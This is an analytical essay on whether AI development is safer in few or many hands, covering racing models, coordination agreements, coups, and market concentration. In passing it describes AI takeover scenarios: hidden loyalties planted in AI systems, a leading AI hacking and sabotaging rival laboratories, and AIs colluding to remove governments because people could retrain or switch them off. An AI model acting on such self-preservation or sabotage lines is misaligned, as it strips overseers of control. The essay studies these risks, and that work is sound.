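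But agreements can suffer from the reverse of the curse, which lets any one member block what the rest want to do. If a pact needs every developer's consent and each independently has a 10% chance of rejecting it, the pact fails 27% of the time with three developers and 88% of the time with twenty. This is probably the best argument for having few developers, because it applies even when they accept that they should decide together.

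History gives some reason to doubt the argument. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed often brought about what people now regard as progress. Their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have stopped saying that the Earth goes round the Sun when the Church told him to. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly done good.

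Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Scholars may once have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. Or humanity may have been lucky, since all those separate ventures amounted to one large bet on science that happened to turn out well. The last explanation matters most for AI, because we cannot use a record of bets that humanity survived to estimate how often a bet would kill everyone.

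A second difficulty with the working paper is who gets a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most others with access presumably thought leaking them would do harm. A vote among everyone with access would have kept the papers secret, but a vote that included the American public might have released them. A vote among AI companies on what to release would leave out nearly everyone the release affects.

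### Harms that need every developer to fail

Some harms become less likely with more developers. Suppose a government wants AI assistants to deny that a massacre took place. It succeeds only if every developer gives in, because otherwise people can ask another assistant. If each gives in with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all *n* developers give in is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that is 1 in 8,000 for three developers and practically zero for twenty. A later section covers whether failures at different companies are independent.

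Much of the dispute about pluralism is therefore about which harms matter more. People who fear an engineered pandemic or an escaped superintelligence want fewer developers, because a single failure can cause such a disaster, while those who fear censorship or extortionate prices want more, since one honest competitor can prevent these harms. Both sides can accept both formulas and still disagree about what to put into them and how bad each outcome would be.

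An attempt to seize power with AI has features of both, because one developer has to make the attempt and all the others have to fail to stop it. Suppose each developer makes an attempt with probability 5%, and each rival fails to stop it with probability 50%. The chance that some attempt succeeds is then roughly

*n* × 5% × (50%)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 5% with one developer, still 5% with two, 3.8% with three and 1.6% with five. Adding a second developer gains nothing on these invented numbers, since it also adds a second possible usurper. If the attacker's AI were so far ahead that no rival could stop it, the 50% would become 100% and every extra developer would add to the danger. So the value of having rivals depends on how evenly matched they are, as well as on how many there are.

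### A race between teams

The curse arises even without competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds competition and shows why the probability of a disaster might itself rise with the number of rivals.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

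A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At an *e* of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival that would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

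*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

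If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is now the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. The runner-up would gain by overtaking a safer leader, so the leader keeps its safety no higher than *Δ*/*e* and takes hardly any precautions when it is barely ahead.

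The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for maximum enmity (*e* = 1). A larger *μ* means that skill matters more in the race and risk-taking matters less.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
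| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and the paper concludes that encouraging groups to merge would reduce it. In the middle row at *μ* = 10, however, five teams are less dangerous than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows how any team is doing, which counts against having rival laboratories watch each other closely. But this result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily behind them. In the cooperative pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Each firm has to know where the other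 is for this to work, so hidden capabilities make the pattern harder to sustain. This treatment of knowledge is more realistic, because real developers watch one another for years and adjust, but a game for two firms cannot show what twenty would do.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier moves. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the choices. However, the players were not running companies, and nobody could audit or fine them.

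Armstrong and his co-authors count only accidents as disasters, so their table would show no disaster if the winner used a perfectly safe AI to dominate everyone else. Their model can therefore support the claim that more teams cause more accidents, but it cannot show that fewer teams would make the world safer overall.

### Fewer laboratories or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of having fewer laboratories and of making them follow the same rule. The model covers the months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every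 laboratory, and it considers only its own share of that loss.

Gan starts from a scenario in which three racing laboratories run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. With two laboratories the risk falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. But if the same three laboratories have to follow a common rule on research, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18 and the risk falls to 6%. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. These risk levels are illustrative and depend on the assumption that slower progress gives safety research time to produce results.

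One laboratory achieves much less by slowing down alone. If it slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

Gan's results support coordination more than having few laboratories, since two unregulated laboratories are far more dangerous than three under a rule. One result even favours openness, because if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because laboratories publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

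### Pacing the Frontier

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The company thought AI might soon design and build its own successors with little human help. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company accepted that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

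On 28 July, four days after the Open Weights letter, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

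The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the first day, when nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also stresses that the tools are for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary.

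The signers did not ask for fewer developers either. One of them, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, looks forward to a multipolar future with many superintelligences and signed in the hope of getting there safely. Still, the statement helps the case for few hands, because the signers work at the competing companies and say that competition stops their employers from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. Another signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which is plausible only because so few countries can build frontier models.

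So far, having only a few leading developers has not been enough to slow the race. On 29 September Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model it can make development safer but does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

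Agreement among a few competitors can also do harm. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI and signed the statement, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems. Truthout objects that the proposed framework could make a few companies indispensable both for defining the dangers and for writing the rules. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas raised a similar problem in 2013, noting that society may be better off if mafia bosses find it hard to cooperate in a cartel that any one of them can wreck. An agreement to slow down is much easier to defend if governments and independent inspectors can see that it restrains only dangerous research, and not competition over prices or customers.

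Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had the opposite complaint, that the statement understated the danger. He thought no security measures or oversight would contain a superintelligence that was improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with part of this but thought the vague wording was an acceptable trade-off for so many signatures.

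### One Western project or several

If fewer developers are safer, should there be only one? Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the fullest reply to the case for few hands, compares a world in which the West merges its AGI projects with one in which it keeps several. It was written by researchers who take extinction and dictatorship equally seriously.

Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also raise standards. Companies have a reason to look for flaws in competitors' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Customers can notice when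 an assistant makes things up, but they can hardly detect that it would misbehave only once it became far more capable.

Merging American AI projects could ease or intensify the race with China. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead and so be able to pause at the dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause.

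The security benefit of merging AI projects is less clear than the simple formula for theft suggests. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and would probably get the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give attackers more ways in than several smaller projects would. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but that thieves would also try harder. Merging would therefore do more to keep model weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill and motive to persist. The government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

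The paper draws a clearer conclusion about power, which it argues a single project would concentrate. The project would have no Western rival with the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, it could keep them for itself, leaving everyone else weaker. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Designers could give the project checks and balances or make it license its models to many companies. But a powerful project could later abandon these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive.

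Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging projects would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because merging would concentrate power. It says it could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if China would not speed up much, or if regulation would fail to restrain racing. That last possibility looks more likely after the White House accord, which lets each company decide how fast to go.

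The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape control. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues put it, and they have not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of dictatorship. Someone who starts from Gan's figure of 75% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project, if it would go more slowly.

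Forethought defends having a handful of projects rather than one, but its argument offers much less support for having twenty. Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers the same middle ground in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*. The essay compares a lone AGI project with the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever holds it, and argues that power corrupts people largely by freeing them from the need for others' approval. Cotton-Barratt thinks three projects would be better, because their owners would compete to sell services to everyone else and could punish an owner who behaved badly. He concedes that more decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards, and that the three owners might still collude.

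Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, several companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Or a single project could train and test the most powerful models but have to share slightly weaker ones with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Cotton-Barratt discusses a similar licensing scheme and warns that whoever granted the licences would need close supervision, because they could put any company that depended on a licence out of business with a single decision.

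## Whether concentrated control can be judged apart from AGI

People on both sides of this dispute usually treat concentrated control and AGI as two dangers that compete for attention. Others reject that choice, arguing that AGI would make concentrated control extreme because a ruler or owner whose AI can do people's jobs no longer needs their cooperation. On this view, someone who dismisses AGI as science fiction also dismisses the worst form of concentrated control.

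Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, calls concentration of power the largest risk in the long run because of what human-level AI might soon make possible. LeCun also ranks this danger first, but partly because he thinks human-level AI is some way off.

Power today is unequal but spread out. According to *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Anyone who wanted to control the world would have to overcome a great many other people.

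### The people a ruler needs

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close parliament. The president needs commanders to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out, and officials to keep the new regime running. Any of them can refuse, and each refusal makes the next one safer. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report by the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on other people in this way.

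AI could remove these dependencies one at a time, until the public had little left to bargain with. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, and software could do the work of officials. Ball adds that a state could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxes on wages, so it would not need willing taxpayers either.

The check weakens long before AI replaces everybody. Suppose a plot fails if any one of *m* people in key posts refuses to take part, and each refuses with probability *q*. If they decide independently, the plot goes ahead with probability

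(1 − *q*)ᵐ.

With *q* at 10%, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5% when the plotter needs 50 people and 59% when the plotter needs five. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch one another and an army may refuse or comply as a whole. But a plotter who needs only five people can also pick the five most loyal.

The same applies to a company. Its staff can object, leak documents or resign, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had some influence because their employers still needed them. A laboratory whose AI does most of the research would need its staff less.

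Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could exploit this in an established democracy. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then use. A military robot with hidden loyalties would pass its security tests and obey its officers until the coup. Or insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while nobody outside could match them.

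The extreme form of concentrated control could arrive somewhat before AGI. The summary focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. An AI might excel at all of these and still lack abilities that AGI would require, such as those needed for nursing. Plans to deal with concentrated control only after AGI arrives could therefore come too late.

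Having many developers helps most against plots by insiders with exclusive access, because rivals with similar AI can expose or resist them. It also helps against hidden loyalties if governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends. It helps much less against a head of state who openly wants obedient machines, because one willing supplier is enough and is easier to find when there are many.

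Wide access to AI models can even make a coup easier to start. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once other models can attack software as well as Anthropic's Mythos can, a few people could disrupt a government at a critical moment without overwhelming force. Holding on to power afterwards would be harder, particularly if everyone else has the same tools.

Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, including most of today's elite and the staff of every laboratory but one, so they have good reason to unite against it. But they would have to notice in time, which might be hard because courts and legislatures work at a human pace, and outsiders may not know how capable a laboratory's best system is or who is using it.

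### An estimate of 23%

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who posts as nonplus. The article puts the probability that a group of fewer than 25 will control humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence before 2100 and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems dependably follow their controllers' intentions.

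The 23% can't be compared directly with an estimate of extinction such as Hubinger's, because the second assumption excludes every future in which AI escapes control. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and people have a 50% chance of solving alignment if it does. The chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people take control is then 80% × 50% × 23%, or about 9%. If the chance of solving alignment is 90% instead, the result is about 17%.

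Alignment research makes it hardest to separate the danger of AI seizing power for itself from the danger of a person using AI to seize power. It makes the first less likely, but it also makes AI a more dependable tool for a person who wants power. A LessWrong post that is also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that reliable AI gives immense power to whoever controls it. Solving alignment would therefore not settle who controls AI, though nobody concludes from this that AI should be unreliable.

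Most of the risk that nonplus sees involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that rely on the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice the growing threat and step in. The order that made Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June 2026 shows that a government can already restrain a leading laboratory.

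The two largest routes to concentrated control call for opposite precautions. A democracy that fears an autocracy's AI has reason to speed up its own laboratories and work closely with them, but one that fears its own leader has reason to keep the government and the laboratories apart. Merging the West's AGI projects might help with the first danger but would make the second worse. Competition between companies, however, does not divide the power of the state they operate in.

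The numbers are mostly guesses. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a person's guesses consistent, but it cannot provide evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has yet observed. The ranking of governments above companies is more useful than the 23% because it depends on an argument that readers can check.

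Others disagree about that ranking. In *New 80k problem profile*, her introduction to the 80,000 Hours article, Rose Hadshar notes that some people who worry about power grabs mainly fear a company's chief executive, while others mainly fear a head of state. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces a CBS exchange in which Amodei, himself a chief executive, said a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments.

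### What would break the parity between companies

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, is less confident that a government could stop a company. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts with a comparison to police, who need cars to catch criminals who have cars. In the same way, people will increasingly need AI to find the software flaws that other AI can exploit, to detect automated fraud, and eventually to defend against other countries' AI-run armies. This defense works as long as the defenders' AI is roughly as good as the attackers'.

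Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. That could change in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, because far more progress would fit into a lead of a few months.

Let *L* be the leader's head start and *d* the time in which AI capability doubles. If the companies follow the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. With a three-month lead, that gives:

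| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

In the case at the bottom of the table, no other company's AI could defend anybody against the leader's. Cotra writes that people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company sold the government AIs trained to obey the chief executive, they would be double agents inside the state. If the company kept its AI to itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the US military. A government can only stop a company that it still understands and can overpower, so nonplus's argument depends on the growth being slow enough for officials to react. One reader, replying to Cotra, thought the government would more likely take over the companies first, which would concentrate power in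 the government instead.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reaches the same condition in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). Millidge uses "monotheism" for a world that one AI controls and "polytheism" for one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. For one AI to win, it must double its capability in a time much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor.

Millidge leans weakly towards thinking this will not happen. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) a second, training a successor takes three to six months, and new chips and power plants take longer still. Older theories imagined an AI that thought at the speed of a computer chip and improved itself within hours. At today's pace, the leader in a close race would get through only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals started their own.

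The returns to self-improvement matter as well. Let *C* be capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*ᵃ,

where *k* sets the pace and *a* measures how much being smarter helps an AI to become smarter still. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential and a rival on the same path stays behind by a constant proportion. If *a* is above 1, the leader's advantage keeps multiplying. If *a* is below 1, rivals catch up proportionally. With *a* at ½, for example, and both companies starting from very little, a leader with a three-month head start is four times as capable as its rival after six months but only 1.2 times as capable after thirty. Millidge suspects that *a* is below 1, because developers have to keep doubling the resources they put into training to get the same improvement again. But an AI that could learn new skills without retraining might improve much faster than this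 suggests.

That was in January. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since reported that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled. If every leading company doubled its speed, they would move only from the first row of the table to the second, and the balance between them would hardly change. It would matter more if one company kept the speed-up to itself. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that fast gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to everything else. He grants that a single AI far ahead in military and security coding could destabilise the world, but thinks this would be much less of a problem if many firms offered similar abilities.

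An AI with a large lead would still have to turn it into lasting superiority before the others caught up. Millidge thinks that winning elections or cornering markets would take too long if rivals were only months behind. Sabotage might be quick enough, since the leading AI could hack into competing laboratories and delete their models or, less conspicuously, introduce small faults that nobody could trace. Good computer security at the second- and third-placed companies therefore helps prevent the leader from making its advantage permanent, as well as protecting trade secrets.

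Millidge concludes that if a singleton would probably be bad, a company that cannot win the race should still compete, because staying close behind gives the winner less time to take over. This is the opposite of the advice from models of racing teams, in which close competition makes accidents more likely. Cotra recognises the same conflict, since keeping several companies level would limit the power of each, but a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. Regulators could hardly engineer a tie in any case, on Cotra's view.

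Cotra prefers two other remedies. First, a company would have to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Second, it would have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would check both. The first rule spreads access without requiring more developers, but it would have prohibited Anthropic from giving Mythos only to selected companies, so it lowers the risk of domination but raises the risk of misuse. The second would protect better against a chief executive than against a head of government, who may be able to change the law.

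### Whether many AIs would protect people

Even if no company pulls far ahead and several AGIs appear within months of each other, the largest could slowly outgrow the rest, since more resources bring faster growth. Human empires and companies eventually suffer from infighting and poor communication, but copies of one AI might have little of either.

Millidge expects coalitions to prevent this, as happens in strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player can usually snowball to victory against the computer but rarely against other people, because they see what is happening and unite against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not all of them together. Millidge concludes that if nobody wins outright at the start, the most likely result is a fairly stable oligopoly of AGIs.

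A world with many AGIs would let people learn from mistakes. If the first AGI turned out badly, they could do better with the second and third, whereas a singleton has to be right first time. Millidge points out that alignment researchers in 2015, asked to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, would almost certainly have failed. Developers managed reasonably well because they had several years of trial and error. Such a world could also survive a few rogue AIs, just as a society can function with some criminals in it, provided that attack is not much easier than defence and most of the other AIs are well behaved.

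But pluralism requires that people still direct the AIs, which a balance of power among AIs does not ensure. Competition might favour AIs that put all their resources into their own growth over those that use some to benefit human beings. Even without competition, the AIs' values could drift as they learn from one another, and most random changes would take those values further from what people want. In a later talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge says we have "no real clue" what a world of many AIs would be like.

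Some researchers think AGI will arrive through many AIs. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, named after a social network for AI agents, describes a growing body of work that treats AGI as a property of many interacting systems rather than of any single model. If this is right, no developer could own AGI just by training the best model. Control might instead go to whoever runs the places where agents meet, trade and find each other, and users might not notice that these places had become the bottleneck.

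Cotra's essay raises a more serious objection. Developers are likely to train their AIs in broadly similar ways, which could give the AIs similar reasons to undermine human control. For example, one AI might run the American military and another the Chinese military, with neither caring about the people it serves. Even if their goals differ, each might achieve few of its goals while people can retrain it or switch it off, so both could do better by removing the two governments and dividing the world between them. The scenario *AI 2027* ends this way. The coalitions that Millidge relies on to restrain a dominant AI could also form against people.

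Millidge's own essay makes this easier to believe. Millidge suggests in a note that rival AGIs might end their stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their power. Whether they would include people in the agreement would depend on how well developers had aligned them. Cooperation between AIs is also less speculative now that the agents in the Hugging Face breach have found ways to communicate that nobody intended.

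A comment on LessWrong under *AI-enabled coups* links the danger of people using AI to seize power with the danger of AI seizing power itself. People who use AI to stage a coup have to trust it with weapons and decisions, and they cannot easily have other people supervise it, because those people might refuse to help. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, the plotters would already have removed most of what stood in its way. The AI would then follow their coup with its own, and it would make little sense to ask which danger had been more pressing.

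### How long the wait is

*The Three AI Pills*, an essay by Mowshowitz, argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. Much of the dispute over concentrated control is of this kind. People who expect AI to remain a useful tool for decades can treat its owners like any other powerful companies, while those who expect superintelligence in 2028 have to ask who will control it. The answer depends partly on how concentrated the industry is today.

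Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how he had changed his mind over about three months. He had watched AI advance in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and had come to think that much of AI research would follow. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) then brought together Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most alarming forecast, which Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

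| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Patel, earlier in 2026 | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation |
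| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029; expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Christiano | A 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not strictly comparable, but their effect on the ranking is clear. Suppose a government starts a ten-year programme to build up independent AI suppliers. The programme would finish with a few years to spare by Erdil's median, but at least six years too late by Patel's dates. In the second case, the companies that lead now, or their close successors, would have AGI. "Near-term" concentration and the concentration that comes with AGI would then involve the same companies, with the same owners, a few years apart.

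Even under Erdil's forecast, it is not safe to treat the two periods separately, because a 20% chance before 2029 is too high to ignore. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one called for a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty on superintelligence.

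A long wait for AGI would restore much of the distinction. If full automation came in 2040 or later, people would live for fourteen years or more with whatever the owners of ordinary AI chose to do, which would matter in its own right. The nurses and parents in AI Now's report already have a complaint that would stand even if nobody ever built AGI. A long wait would also give new companies time to overtake the present leaders. Mowshowitz sees a real risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. *AI #194* advises readers to prepare also for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

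If AGI arrives soon, the distribution of computing power over the next few years matters a great deal, because it may decide who is ahead when AI begins to improve itself. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August 2026 conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, covers this question. Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each unit of computing power than others do, so they can outbid everyone else for it. Neither speaker could identify a force strong enough to counter centralisation.

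## Whether the market for AI models tends towards monopoly

If two companies can outbid everybody else for computing power, the market for AI models might keep narrowing until only one company is left. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Rivals in such a market tend to fail or merge even if nobody cheats. If the market for AI models is a natural monopoly, many developers will survive only with help from governments. Otherwise, Naam may be right that the danger comes mainly from people who restrict AI on purpose.

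### The cost condition

Let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of producing *Q* units, which here are answers from a model. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide the work,

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

Products that are expensive to create and cheap to supply often meet this condition. Suppose a model costs *F* to train and *c* for each answer, so that the total cost of *Q* answers is *C*(*Q*) = *F* + *cQ*. If two firms share the customers, both pay *F*, so one firm could serve everyone for *F* less. If the two models are identical, each firm undercuts the other until the price falls to *c*, and neither earns back its training cost. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its prices.

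The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, but answering one more question costs very little. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes and disputes this argument and a second one about data. In the second argument, a popular assistant collects more questions and corrections than an unpopular one. Its owner can train on them, which improves the model and attracts more users, who supply more data. An early lead could grow this way until nobody can catch up.

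According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra find a similar tendency in economies of scale and scope. Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A general model offers them because a coding tool, a legal assistant and a tutor can all be built from the same training run.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

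Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are not large compared with the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and running ChatGPT for its users cost around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, one firm would spend $6 billion to serve everybody, and two firms sharing the customers would spend $7 billion between them. That still meets the formal condition for a natural monopoly, but a market this size can easily pay a sixth more for a second supplier. The condition could fail if each extra answer cost more as a firm grew, for instance because it had run out of cheap electricity.

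The $1 billion figure is speculative, however, and covers only training. Research, failed experiments and salaries are fixed costs too, and a company at the frontier has to keep paying them. The leading developers were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote their essay, which attributes the losses mostly to investment in research and growth. If that investment never ends, it should be counted in the fixed costs, *F*, and the market looks more like a natural monopoly than their example suggests.

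Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about fast following, which means matching a leading model some months later at a fraction of its cost. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 did too, and that anyone can now repeat the training run for about the same price.

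They give two reasons to expect fast following to last. The first is that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so after *t* months a follower pays a fraction

2^(−*t*/8)

of the original price. DeepSeek's model came out 21 months after GPT-4, when the trend would predict a cost of about $16 million. The second is that performance rises slowly with computing power. If doubling a model's performance takes a hundred times the computing power, a model 90% as good needs only about half as much.

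These reasons support a smaller discount than the essay implies by calling models "cheap". For the first reason alone, a follower who waits six months pays 59% of the leader's price. A follower that also settles for 90% of the performance pays about 30%. That saving helps, but a university still can't afford 30% of several billion dollars. Followers can save more only by other means, such as reading the leader's published research or training on its model's answers. The leader can limit both by no longer publishing and by not releasing its best model.

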